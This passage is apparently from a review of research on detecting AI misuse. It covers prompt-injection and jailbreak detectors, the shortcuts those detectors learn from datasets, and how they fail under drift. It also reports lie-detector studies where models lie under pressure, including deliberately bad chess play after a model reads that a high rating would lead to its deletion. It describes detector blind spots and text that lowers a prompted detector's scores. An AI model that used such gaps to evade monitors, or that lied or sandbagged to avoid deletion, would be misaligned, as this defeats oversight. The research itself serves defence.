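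The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America. They had ChatGPT write reports on staff wages and hiring (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). They also asked it for fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, requests that might look suspicious on their own, depending on the wording.

OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 on its 1-to-6 scale for the impact of influence campaigns. Few campaigns score above 2.

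Scammers' requests can be just as dull. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. These scammers most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. The people running a romance scam from Cambodia used ChatGPT for advertising copy, technical support, bookkeeping and translation between supervisors and workers.

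In another case from the same report, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. HarmBench tests requests like the one for a plan, but not requests like the editing job, which the model completed.

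Some collections leave out such requests on purpose. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), a set of politically harmful requests, excludes any that could plausibly be either innocent or malicious, to keep the labels clear. *HarmBench* likewise consists of tasks that most reasonable people would not want a public chatbot to perform. These rules are sensible for testing whether a model refuses, but they remove requests for translation, editing and bookkeeping from the data.

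A safety-tuned model could easily write this kind of attack data, because it has no reason to refuse a request to translate a friendly message. Labeling the data is harder, because the same prompt could be harmful from one account and harmless from another. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. Many Americans hold that view and might ask a chatbot to help them express it. More realistic training data therefore won't help a detector whose only input is the prompt.

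The reports also contain a counterexample to the claim that attackers avoid incriminating language. In isolated cases, workers in the Cambodian scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

### What the company reports leave out

The reports seldom include the prompts. They summarize what users asked for and sometimes show an excerpt of the output. A reader can learn that a scammer wanted a translation, but not how long the request was or how the scammer phrased it. Researchers therefore can't use the reports to measure how much AdvBench's wording differs from that of real misuse prompts.

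Readers also can't work out from OpenAI's case studies how common ordinary-looking misuse is, because OpenAI picks cases that illustrate something and doesn't publish counts of harmful requests by type. Once investigators have found a suspicious account, they can read everything in it, including the bookkeeping, so a case study will contain many ordinary-looking requests even if a single obviously harmful one led them to the account. OpenAI's estimates of the scams' size rest mainly on what the scammers themselves typed, which it couldn't verify.

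The biggest omission from the case studies is misuse that nobody caught. Operators who never typed anything suspicious, or who spread their activity across many accounts, are less likely to appear in them. Others leave no logs for OpenAI to search, such as the staff described in the Chinese user's status reports, who ran AI models on their own equipment. If people who escape notice are more careful than those who get caught, real misuse resembles the public attack collections even less than the case studies suggest.

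## What detectors learn from mixed datasets, and how testing hides it

Many public attack collections contain only attacks. To train a detector on one, a developer has to add harmless text from somewhere else, such as office emails or ordinary questions to a chatbot. The detector may then learn to tell the collections apart, as the Android malware detectors did with app stores.

Mosscap is a collection of attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. In the version Fomin used for *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), all of the roughly 10,000 examples are labeled as attacks, and all begin with the same instructions to the chatbot, including the same password. A detector could classify every example correctly by recognizing those instructions, without using the user's message.

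### How a source gives away the label

Suppose a developer trains a detector on attacks from one generator and harmless prompts from real users. The generator ends 95% of its attacks with a full stop, while users end 10% of their prompts with one. Training favors any feature that separates the two groups, whether or not it relates to harm, so the detector gives the full stop a large weight.

The developer then tests the detector on examples set aside at random from the same data. These examples have the same punctuation habits, so a detector that looked only at the full stop would catch 95% of the attacks and flag 10% of the harmless prompts. A real detector can combine dozens of such habits and get an almost perfect score. But if real attackers punctuate like other users, the full-stop rule will flag 10% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts, which is no better than chance.

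In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found errors of this kind in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets, and tested them on HarmBench, where they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests across seven chat models. One of the two harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca may simply have learned that commands are harmless.

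In a more controlled experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each attack with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had therefore relied heavily on phrasing. Which aspect of phrasing mattered is less clear, because the rewriting may also have brought the requests closer to the style of Alpaca, a dataset written mostly by an earlier OpenAI model.

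A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also reached 84–100% accuracy on the original datasets. Security researchers recommend this kind of crude check, and the result suggests that a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a detector has learned what makes text harmful.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two datasets, which makes shortcuts especially easy to learn. Fomin tested whether a much larger mixture would solve the problem, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets and several kinds of harmless text. Fomin trained linear classifiers, which add up weighted activations to produce a score, and evaluated them in two ways.

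In cross-validation, the usual method, the researcher randomly divides the examples into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Each test set therefore contains examples from datasets that the classifier has already seen. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains on every dataset except one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Learning the quirks of the training datasets then helps the classifier only if the missing dataset shares them. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, leaving 17.

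Using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. It ranked a harmless text above an attack in about 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four models, the gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B to 16.5 for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B.

Six of the datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison for each one.

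| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't, which would worry anyone running a detector on office email. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so differences of one or two points between them mean little.

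The results also varied unpredictably between models. InjecAgent is a set of attacks that hide instructions in the results of an AI agent's tools. Without training on any of these attacks, the classifier caught 98.9% of them with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

However, leaving out a dataset also removes examples of real attacks, along with the shortcuts. Without Mosscap, the classifier loses nearly all its examples of password extraction, so it faces an unfamiliar kind of attack. The gap combines the two effects, and we can't tell from its size alone how much comes from shortcuts.

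Fomin argues that datasets with only one label don't explain the gap, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text. This is only partly convincing, because the classifiers tested on those five datasets had still trained on the single-label ones and could have learned shortcuts from them.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that could benefit from doubts about freely available detectors. But the main result concerns Fomin's own classifiers, and the datasets and code are public, so others can check it. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a detector on 16 public benchmarks, also includes a leave-one-dataset-out test.

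### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for the shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, and a large positive weight means the feature counts strongly toward classifying a text as an attack. If a feature is a real sign of an attack, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is left out of training.

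Fomin's retention score measures this. If w is a feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ is its weight after training without dataset i, then

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w across all the datasets

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 when the detector is trained on all the datasets. When the datasets are left out one at a time, the weight usually stays between 3.6 and 4.2, but it falls to 0.8 without one collection of emails. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio, 0.8 / 4.0 = 0.2, which shows that most of its weight depended on those emails. An average over 18 datasets would hide that drop.

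Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were for Gemma (44%). The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the figure for Llama would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on harmless text, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

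The score can also misclassify a real sign of an attack as a shortcut. A feature that represents asking for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though such a request may well be an attack. Mosscap accounted for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset, so some of those shortcuts may be real signs of an attack.

Fomin found better evidence that shortcuts were available by training a classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A detector could therefore nearly always work out the source from the activations, and for most of the datasets the source determined the label.

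### Why the standard fixes failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and penalizing the detector during training for carrying information about an example's source. The remedies changed overall accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test by between -1.75 and +0.7 points.

Deleting the 16 activation patterns that best identified the source dataset caused the largest loss. It reduced accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, although it improved accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4. Deleting 16 random patterns changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, and a developer can't simply delete it.

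Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed Llama's average AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The study shows that ordinary testing overstates performance on new datasets and that a detector can easily identify which dataset an example came from. A causal link between the two is plausible but not established.

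### Good scores on familiar formats

Detectors that people already use show the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released detectors of prompt injection. At a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless inputs, PIGuard, one of them, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% in AgentDojo, where the instructions are in the results of an agent's tools. PIGuard also gave the highest possible attack score to a tool's harmless message that a password had been updated.

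PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in the output of shopping tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording gave PIGuard no advantage when the attack appeared in a new format, although the comparison included only nine instructions that were not in the training data.

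A detector from Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent benchmarks. Its training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks Liu used, but included similar kinds of agent input. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the shopping tools, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was almost unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo. Liu concludes that benchmark scores mostly measure how closely a benchmark resembles a detector's training data. This explanation is better supported for two of the detectors, because the other 13 had not published enough of their training data for Liu to audit.

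### A repair that works only on its own examples

Developers often respond to false alarms by adding similar harmless examples to the training data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) show how this can appear to work when it hasn't. Their benchmark has a main collection of 35,000 prompts and several separate stress tests. The best of the three detectors they trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out prompts from the main collection and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

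They then tried 872 harmless prompts from public chat and instruction datasets, chosen because they discussed subjects such as security or instructions to chatbots. The same detector flagged 31.4% of them. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of these prompts, because the detector often scored them as near-certain attacks. A simpler word-based detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help making a legal research tool resist hijacking.

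Shire and Kim next added 419 harmless examples about security, written for the purpose, and retrained the detector.

| Harmless prompts in the test | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Taken from public datasets | 31.4% | 31.0% |

A developer who checked only the first group would think the problem was solved. The detector seems to have learned to recognize prompts like the added ones, not harmless discussion of security in general. Adding between 100 and 419 examples made no consistent difference to results on the second group. Adding examples that resemble the public prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test this.

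The way the main collection was built may have created its own shortcut. GPT-4o-mini, a safety-tuned model, reworded every harmless prompt in it. About half of the attacks came from public datasets, and the paper describes no rewording for those. A detector could therefore learn that text not in GPT-4o-mini's style is probably an attack, which would lead it to flag real users' prompts. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the detector flagged 37.0% of the prompts from one public chat dataset but only 4.7% of the 68 prompts from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions. Phrasing also mattered, since the detector flagged 59.1% of public prompts with constructions such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the rest.

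GPT-4o-mini also wrote the attacks for a test of how well detectors work on unfamiliar subjects, with 250 attacks each for medicine, law, finance and computer code. The harmless text came from existing specialist collections. DistilBERT, a smaller detector, caught at least 99% of the attacks in the first three subjects but only 43.5% in code. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, though this rate varied a lot between training runs.

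The low score on code shows a real weakness, but the three high scores are hard to interpret. The detector may have handled the new vocabulary well, or it may have recognized the style of GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote some of its training attacks. The test's attacks and harmless text were again written by different authors, so a detector could score well by recognizing authorship. If safety training made GPT-4o-mini's attacks milder or more alike, the test would contain the same distortion as the training data and couldn't reveal it.

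Shire and Kim acknowledge part of this problem. Their best detector's F1 score was 0.997 on the part of the main test that GPT-4o-mini generated from templates, and 0.983 on the rest. They warn that attacks from other generators or written by people could be harder to catch.

### Attacks that score as safe

A detector that has learned the wrong features may still be confident when it scores an unfamiliar attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied this through calibration, which is how closely a detector's scores match the actual frequency of attacks. If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are attacks.

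Biswas tested three released detectors (ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2). For each, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset of direct prompt injections, then kept that threshold for every other test. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) |
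|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, from the dataset used for the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Hidden instructions that change the output, such as its language | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The missed attacks scored close to zero in every row with enough of them to measure, which Biswas reports as 0.99 to 1.00 confidence that they were harmless. These figures sound worse than they are because the detection thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. Any attack that scores below a threshold of 0.004 must have a confidence of at least 0.996. Biswas points this out and adds that the missed attacks usually scored well below the threshold, averaging about 0.001 to 0.007.

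A standard measure of calibration can hide the problem when most texts are harmless, because a detector can look well calibrated overall while giving most attacks very low scores. For scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 over all the texts but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that scored every text at zero would have had an overall error of 60 / 838, or about 0.072.

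A system that sends only uncertain cases to a slower monitor or a person would rarely send the injections these detectors missed. In tests on two small open models, the missed injections worked about as often as the ones the detectors caught.

Biswas also found a shortcut by accident. An initial detector, trained on the direct injections, flagged almost every harmless document because it had learned to recognize text from outside its training domain. Biswas dropped that detector from the study.

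### Real users' prompts

Tests with real users' prompts avoid some of these problems, at least for harmless text. Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors raised far too many false alarms on two collections of real prompts. On one of them, WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model when thresholds were set on Dolly. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did.

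Part of the reason was that two of the detectors had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. They gave new Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so the thresholds set on Dolly prompts were too low. One of these detectors, a linear probe on Llama 2, caught 95.4% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold, but flagged 19.8% of real users' prompts in ToxicChat. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught 70.5% of attacks.

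The choice of attack examples mattered just as much. One detector compares each new prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples in the format of one jailbreak family. On Llama 3, the detection rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average rate for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of that family and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

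Even a few badly formatted entries could affect a detector's score. Three malformed texts had nothing to do with the jailbreaks, but on Llama 2, the detector's AUROC for that family tended to be higher when more of them happened to be among its stored examples (a correlation of 0.83).

The harmless prompts in this study came from ordinary use, but the attacks were published jailbreaks, many of them generated by automated methods. The results are therefore better evidence about false alarms than about how many real attacks the detectors would miss.

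### Why these tests can't isolate safety training

All of these studies measure differences between datasets, some written by people and others by models. Fomin's results don't differ consistently between the two kinds. When training left out AdvBench, which is mostly machine-written, the classifier still caught 90.8% of its requests, compared with 42.8% for HarmBench, which people wrote. But its accuracy was almost the same on WildJailbreak, where models wrote the jailbreaks (78.6%), and on Mosscap, which consists of people's attempts to extract a password (79.4%). These datasets also differ in subject, length and format, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of machine writing and even weaker evidence about the effect of safety training.

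Reusing public datasets does not always avoid synthetic data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a benchmark built from public datasets rather than newly generated prompts, partly to keep researchers' assumptions about attacks out of the data. One of those datasets is AdvBench, whose prompts were written by a language model.

A leave-one-dataset-out test also depends on its datasets being independent. Fomin notes that it will understate the problem when datasets share a method. If several developers generate attacks with the same safety-tuned model, leaving out one of their datasets still leaves that model's patterns in the training data. Leaving out all of one generator's data would be stricter, but it wouldn't remove patterns that safety-tuned models share. A detector could then pass every such test and still miss attacks from people who don't write like any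 of the generators.

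## How detectors fare as attacks change and new kinds appear

Collecting more real attacks may not be enough for a developer who thinks models write unrealistic ones. Real attacks go out of date, and a collection of them contains only the kinds that someone has already noticed. When researchers tested detectors trained on natural examples against later or different ones, those detectors lost accuracy too.

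### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A detector trained on the first month and run unchanged on the other nine missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end. Malware detectors also get worse over time, as the Android experiments showed. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malware-generated web domains miss far more as the gap between training and testing grows.

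The researchers then retrained the detector every week. Paying people to label every new prompt would cost too much, so each week's version labeled the new prompts itself. The next version trained on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

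Self-labeling works when attacks change slowly. Suppose someone adds a new opening paragraph to a popular jailbreak. Most of the text is still familiar, so the detector flags it, and the next version learns that the new paragraph also appears in attacks. If a later variant keeps that paragraph and drops some of the older text, the detector can still recognize it. But if a jailbreak is so unfamiliar that the detector scores it as harmless, it enters the training data labeled harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

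The method also needs enough labeled data at the start. When people labeled only the first week of data, the self-labeling detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a detector that never retrained and 99.8% for one that retrained on correct labels. Another variant started with a full month of labels but retrained only on the half of the new prompts where its predictions were least certain. It also did slightly worse than no retraining, probably because the detector mislabels those prompts most often. The differences are small, and the researchers ran each variant only once.

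The timeline is partly a simulation. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten texts a day, favoring those with many votes or quickly rising vote counts, and paired each with a different harmful request from public datasets. Each text therefore appears about 39 times on average, so the detector's retraining data often already included the same jailbreak with a different request. Some repetition is realistic because real users copy popular jailbreaks, but votes don't measure how often people used each one.

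The dataset is also old and covers only general-purpose, single-message jailbreaks written by people. Piet and colleagues assumed attackers don't know about the detector, but someone who could test prompts against it might change tactics much faster.

### Attacks unlike the training data

The retrained detector caught only 14% of the successful attacks from one automated method and 10% from another, neither of which was in its training data. It had trained on jailbreaks written by people and missed most of these program-generated ones, which is the reverse of the usual worry about synthetic data.

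Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that judges a prompt by its effect. When a response looks harmful, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request and checks whether that jailbreak gets the model to answer other harmful requests. It caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks from the two new methods. In the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate.

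This monitor needs no training on attacks, but it acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, and it relies on another classifier to recognize that answer as harmful. It also has to query a model repeatedly for each suspicious prompt. The researchers suggest using it to find new jailbreaks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data.

Another approach is to detect when a new attack method has appeared. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compared a model's activations on recent attacks with its activations on attacks from each known method. Their system raises an alarm only if no known method explains the recent attacks. One version, which uses only the last few prompts, detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. Another, which accumulates evidence over the whole history, detected 64.8%. Adding either version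 to an existing defense increased the share of successful jailbreaks flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The system takes a stream of attacks as input, so developers can use it to detect when new attacks have replaced known ones, but not to find a few new attacks among a million ordinary prompts.

### Repairing a detector with synthetic data

Synthetic data can be very effective once someone has noticed a new threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. The first version, trained on about 200,000 examples, had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.94 on six public benchmarks, but 0.22 to 0.84 on six new threats from live traffic.

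For each threat, the team gathered at least 30 examples and had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. It used several models partly for variety and partly because a single model refused too many requests. The team set aside the original examples before building the tests, which were drawn mostly from real traffic. After retraining, the detector scored 0.96 to 0.99 on the six threats.

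The detector's first version caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling. With one jailbreak technique, it caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless prompts in the same style. The synthetic data fixed both problems. The same models wrote the harmful and harmless examples, so the detector couldn't use authorship to tell them apart.

Sangfor's process handled 14 of 15 new threats in about two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the generators wrote poorly, so the problem there was lack of ability rather than unwillingness. This is good evidence that commercial models can write useful attack data when they have real examples to work from, even though they refuse some requests.

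Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's own product and chose the six threats from the fifteen. Some of the threats reflected new rules more than new tactics. The lowest score was for misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which other companies' detectors also mostly let through, perhaps because nobody had trained them to block it. The tests contained the same kinds of threat as the new training data, so they don't show how the detector would do on the next new kind.

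### Training on a model's own lies

Research on lie detectors tests more directly whether natural training data solves the problem. A lie detector looks for statements that an AI model makes while believing them to be false. Earlier detectors had failed on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and one theory was that they failed because they were trained on lies the model hadn't produced itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this theory in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026).

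The researchers collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then put it under pressure. In one setting, a model acting as a family's publicist denied a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked neutrally. In another, a model chose a bad chess move after reading that a high rating would lead to its deletion.

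They then trained Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Neither longer training nor mixing in more types of lies closed the gap.

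Whether a detector's training transferred depended on how similar the situations looked. Training on cases where a model denied being able to do something helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help them catch lies told in role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The model may not know why it gave an answer. Some models picked a wrong answer because a star marked it, then justified the choice on other grounds. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to the effect of the star, the model isn't hiding anything, and training can't teach it to report something it can't detect.
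- Some of the lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the user's opinion without any plan to mislead, so the detector learns to spot agreement.
- Pressure may change what the model believes. A model playing a publicist may accept the publicist's version of events while in that role, and the detector then learns to spot the role.

In all three cases, the detector can score well on familiar lies by learning to recognize the setting. The published examples suggest this could also happen because the pressure often appears only in the lying transcript. For instance, the honest chess player has no rating limit. The models produced the lies themselves, but the researchers designed the situations, and a detector can infer the label from the situation just as it can from a generator's style.

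The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in detectors that use a model's activations or its answers to follow-up questions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested three such detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. The detectors' median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on the instructed models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones.

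Some of that loss came from badly placed thresholds. One detector's balanced accuracy was 0.52 on the trained lies, close to guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still usually ranked lies above honest answers. Two of the detectors also did badly when the researchers produced one of the same hidden behaviors through instructions rather than training, which suggests that the kind of lie mattered as well as the training. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise found no signal of deception that was stable across tasks. Adam-Day, Cundy and Gleave found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a change in the data could make a detector wrongly flag many honest responses.

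### When the labels are wrong

Lies are hard to label because the label depends on what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their original labels with access to the correct answers and other background, and about 25% of the labels changed. In cases where a model seemed to favor statements because it thought they were its own, 46% of the labels were unstable. The researchers found it "difficult to trust even our best labels".

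Errors like these can make a detector look worse than it is or train it to detect the wrong thing. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them had beliefs that differed from their outputs. Detectors may have failed on those models because the models were not lying.

These problems limit the comparison with attack detectors. People can usually tell from the text whether a prompt asks for something harmful, though not always, as with the scammers' translation requests. The first of the three explanations also doesn't apply to a detector that reads someone else's prompts. Hopkins and colleagues warn that harm detectors may fail on new kinds of harm for similar reasons, but they tested only lies.

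### How much of the loss to blame on synthetic data

Detectors trained on natural data failed in these ways too, so a developer shouldn't assume that synthetic data causes all of a detector's losses in use. Suppose a detector trained on synthetic attacks catches 95% of new synthetic attacks but only 70% of this month's real ones, a drop of 25 percentage points. A second detector, trained on last year's real attacks, catches 95% of other attacks from last year and 80% of this month's, a drop of 15 points. The first detector might then have lost about 15 points even with real training data, so only about 10 would be due to synthetic data. Without the second detector, the developer would probably attribute all 25 points to synthetic data.

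Leave-one-dataset-out tests also mix the effects of shortcuts with those of unfamiliar attacks. To isolate the effect of synthetic data, researchers would need to compare synthetic attacks with real ones that are equally old and equally different from the test attacks.

Differences in coverage explain some of the apparent conflict in the evidence on variety. Adding more types of lies to the mix didn't help with types that were still missing, while Sangfor's synthetic examples worked because they covered the threats in the test. A few realistic examples of a new attack may therefore help more than thousands of realistic examples of old ones.

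### Asking a model instead of training one

A developer can also ask a general-purpose model whether a prompt is harmful. This kind of prompted detector doesn't have to be trained on attack data, although the model's general training data will have included text about attacks. In the lie study, Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it whether there had been a lie. But it was much larger than the Gemma models and wasn't tested on their lies, so this result doesn't show that prompting works better than training for a given model.

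*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that several general models beat five specialized detectors of misuse on a score combining detection and false alarms. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 18.9% for the best specialized system, which worked by prompting an older GPT model. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) also reports a higher F1 score for a prompted model (0.844) than for the best specialized safety model (0.804).

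*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found more mixed results. The table shows a strong detector of each type for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, and a strong trained detector for prompt injections.

| Task | Detector | Type | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Trained | 94.9% | 0.0% |
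| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Trained | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Trained | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The prompted models caught at most 69.2% of the prompt injections, but the researchers had asked them to look for harm rather than injections. PIGuard may not keep its lead on other tests, since it missed nearly all the attacks in one of Liu's agent benchmarks.

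The jailbreak test included harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The median trained detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of these, compared with 14.2% for the median prompted model. One would expect this mistake from a detector that has learned what attacks look like. For one jailbreak technique, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks.

Prompted detectors are also slower. The median prompted model took 37 times as long as the median trained detector on jailbreaks, and the leading commercial models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. Prompted detectors also have a security weakness because they follow instructions. Biswas found that a prompted 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.909 on hidden instructions that change a model's output, while two trained detectors scored 0.42 and 0.62. But adding text addressed to the detector lowered the prompted model's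 average attack score from 0.049 to 0.017, while both trained detectors' scores rose.

OpenAI has released a detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, that falls between the two types. OpenAI trained it to apply whatever written policy a developer supplies, so the developer can add a new kind of harm by describing it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for harms that are new or changing, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Inside OpenAI, smaller classifiers select which content a similar model reads, so an attack they miss may never reach it.

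#### Prompted detectors still need realistic tests

A developer who uses a prompted detector still has to choose the model and the wording of the question, and small changes can affect accuracy. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line question with a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. Fomin also warns that testing a prompted detector with only one prompt can be misleading.

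The test also has to be large enough to measure a low false-alarm rate. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, the hypothetical chatbot with a million prompts would have about 13,000 false alarms. *BELLS-O* also included no live traffic, so it doesn't measure how any of these systems would do with a particular company's users.

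Synthetic tests can favor a detector that never trained on synthetic attacks. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, beating the other systems by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. After a different model reworded those prompts, the small Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Waibl and colleagues concluded that it had been picking up on the other Mistral model's writing style.

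## Constitutional Classifiers and other working detectors trained on synthetic data

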